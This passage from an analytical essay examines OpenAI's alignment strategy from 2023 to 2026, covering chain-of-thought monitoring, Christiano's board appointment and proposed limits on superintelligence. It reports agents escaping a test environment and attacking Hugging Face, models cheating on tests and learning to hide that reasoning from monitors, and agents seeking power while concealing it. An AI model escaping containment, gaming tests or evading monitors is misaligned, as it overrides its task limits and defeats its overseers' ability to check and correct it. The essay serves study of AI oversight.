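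OpenAI uses two main kinds of training for this, and Pachocki described a weakness in each. In one, a grader, usually another AI system, rewards actions that fit a written set of principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations that training didn't cover. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki wrote that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere and acted far outside their task.

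The other kind of training draws on the good behavior a model has already learned about from human text. It can fail when developers then train the model hard on difficult objectives, because the model can learn to bend well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki reported progress and considered GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he wasn't confident that alignment would keep improving faster than general ability.

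### The bet on reading models' reasoning

Pachocki wrote that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, and that people probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Checking whether alignment has worked is therefore arguably more important for now than the alignment methods. To do this, OpenAI has mainly bet on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

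The method depends on neither rewarding nor punishing the model's reasoning during training. Suppose a model earns reward when its code passes a test, and writes in its reasoning that it will cheat by recognizing the test. A monitor can catch this. If developers then punish the model for writing such thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore tries to base rewards only on results, which leaves the model with no direct incentive to hide its plans in its reasoning.

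This rule affected how OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki wrote that the company hid the model's chain of thought from users so that nobody would later press OpenAI to make the reasoning look acceptable. He added in a footnote that a secondary reason was to stop rivals from training their own models on it. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI would shape a product around long-term safety, but the commercial motive weakens that evidence.

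Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Pachocki, soon endorsed further work on the approach in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), while warning that it lets some misbehavior through. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well the method works. It presented the method as a response to decisions that are "difficult to supervise directly", the problem the Superalignment team had tried to solve by other means.

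By September 2026 Pachocki thought the remedy was weakening. Models now reason while talking to people, using tools and working with other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so supervised and unsupervised reasoning have become harder to separate. Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He hoped to combine the method with monitors that read a network's internal activity, and he expected doubts about monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

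### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main difficulty | People can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves | Models may not carry their values into new situations |
| Main way of checking | Automated searches for bad behavior and its internal signs, with tests on deliberately misaligned models | Reading the chain of thought, with declining reliability |
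| Automated researcher | Roughly human-level, to align later systems | Still a top priority, with people remaining part of the process |
| Deadline for alignment | Four years | None |
| Compute for alignment | 20% of what OpenAI had secured to date | No figure |
| Outlook | Optimistic that a concerted effort could solve the problem | No laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer |

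By 2026 Pachocki treated generalization, which had already appeared in a footnote to the old announcement, as the main difficulty. He treated models' growing ability to undermine supervision as a danger to monitoring. Human supervision had become less of a separate topic, partly because AI systems were already doing most of the grading.

The plan for an automated researcher changed less. Pachocki put it first among OpenAI's three main priorities and described a cycle in which people and AI systems would work on alignment together. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in a companion post it had met its goal of building an automated research intern and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks, while the researcher would also choose its own questions. By mid-August,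 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

None of these figures separates alignment from other research, which makes it very hard to infer what OpenAI believes from what it builds. An AI system that can run alignment experiments can also help make the next model more capable. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the two goals look very similar as directions for technology. Pachocki had written that OpenAI chose not to focus on mathematics because he felt more urgency about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build their own more capable successors. Mowshowitz welcomed the warning but wished the company were steering away from self-improvement.

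Kahn found a circular argument in the essay. Pachocki's best reason for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defenses against dangerous AI, which meant building more powerful AI to defend against powerful AI. But Pachocki also wanted companies to slow down when they lacked confidence in safety. The two positions are compatible if a company trains only as far as its defenses require, but the essay gives no rule for deciding how far that is. Pachocki did warn against using the need for defense as an excuse for recklessness.

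OpenAI's stated position changed most on what should happen if alignment fell behind. In 2023 it hoped that if the team failed, its findings would at least help others plan. In 2026 Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common, and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety standards.

### A critic on the board

Three days after Pachocki's essay appeared, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. He had worked on this problem longer than almost anyone and had helped develop RLHF, debate and iterated amplification.

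In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but cautioned that these were subjective estimates. They imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if no such loss occurs in the first.

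He worried that developers, by training AI agents to get as much reward as they can, could teach them to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that the risk was more than theoretical. If AI systems also took over AI research completely, the following six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous nine years or so, which would leave little time to correct a mistake.

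Christiano said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI companies by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. His appointment is still evidence about who has authority at OpenAI. The company's committee has had the power to delay a release since September 2024, when Altman left it, and Christiano can now help decide when to use that power. A company that wanted only reassuring publicity would have found an easier candidate, although one appointment doesn't show how the board will act when a delay is expensive.

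### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should exceed people, as a way to keep people in control while AI continued to improve. They wrote in their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

Constantin (2026) summarized the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and improving that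 probability to 1 in 4 lowers the perplexity to 4. Perplexity is fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't directly show how far a model exceeds people at persuasion, hacking or research.

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in an OpenAI post that it would be "unintuitively risky" to stop the creation of superintelligence, although they also suggested an agreed limit on how fast AI capability could grow each year. OpenAI had therefore shown some willingness to accept limits before 2026, but being willing to give up superintelligence altogether was a clear change.

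The 2023 Superalignment project treated the danger as mainly a technical problem, though one that also required new institutions. Altman and Brockman also went beyond this reasoning in their 2026 post, writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). On that view, even if the Superalignment team had met its goal, it would still not have been safe to build a system of unlimited ability.

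The proposal is limited evidence that OpenAI believes in the problem, because it is only a statement. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Shared rules might also suit a leading company that feared a faster rival. OpenAI's actions in September are more informative. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said it had done so "at a real competitive cost". A pause uses up time that a company could have spent on its next product. But OpenAI would have reason to stop an agent that breaks out of its systems even if it weren't worried about superintelligence.

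### Which explanations fit best

The claim that OpenAI never believed in the problem is the hardest to defend. Its executives paused valuable training, put someone on the board who thought the industry was not on track, and kept returning to the subject long after the team had lost its publicity value. Each of these actions could have had a selfish motive, and Pachocki's views in 2026 are poor evidence of what Altman thought in 2023. Even so, the simpler explanation is that at least some of OpenAI's leaders were worried throughout.

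The refusals of compute fit much better with the view that OpenAI believed in the problem but also had other priorities. That view also fits what happened later, when OpenAI warned about superintelligence for years but announced its most demanding precautions only after its own agents had escaped. The leadership conflict probably weakened the team's position and determined when the team ended. The merger explains where some of the research went, but not why OpenAI had given the original team so little compute.

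A change of technical approach explains the work of 2025 and 2026 better than it explains the events of 2024. OpenAI had begun developing reasoning models before the team closed, and Pachocki wrote that its researchers saw the value of chain-of-thought monitoring at about the same time. Some managers may therefore have thought they had a better way to supervise future models. But when Leike resigned, he complained of losing out to products, not to a rival alignment project, and Altman and Brockman emphasized testing new models in their reply.

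"Products" may also be too narrow a word for what OpenAI put ahead of Superalignment. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had long seen access to far more compute, and a focus on a few methods that scale, as the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI affects the world. An executive who believed this could give chips to RLSlow instead of Superalignment and sincerely think it was the safer choice. An executive who cared only about revenue would have refused the team in the same way. Research budgets from 2023 and 2024 might show which motive was behind the decision, but OpenAI has not published them.
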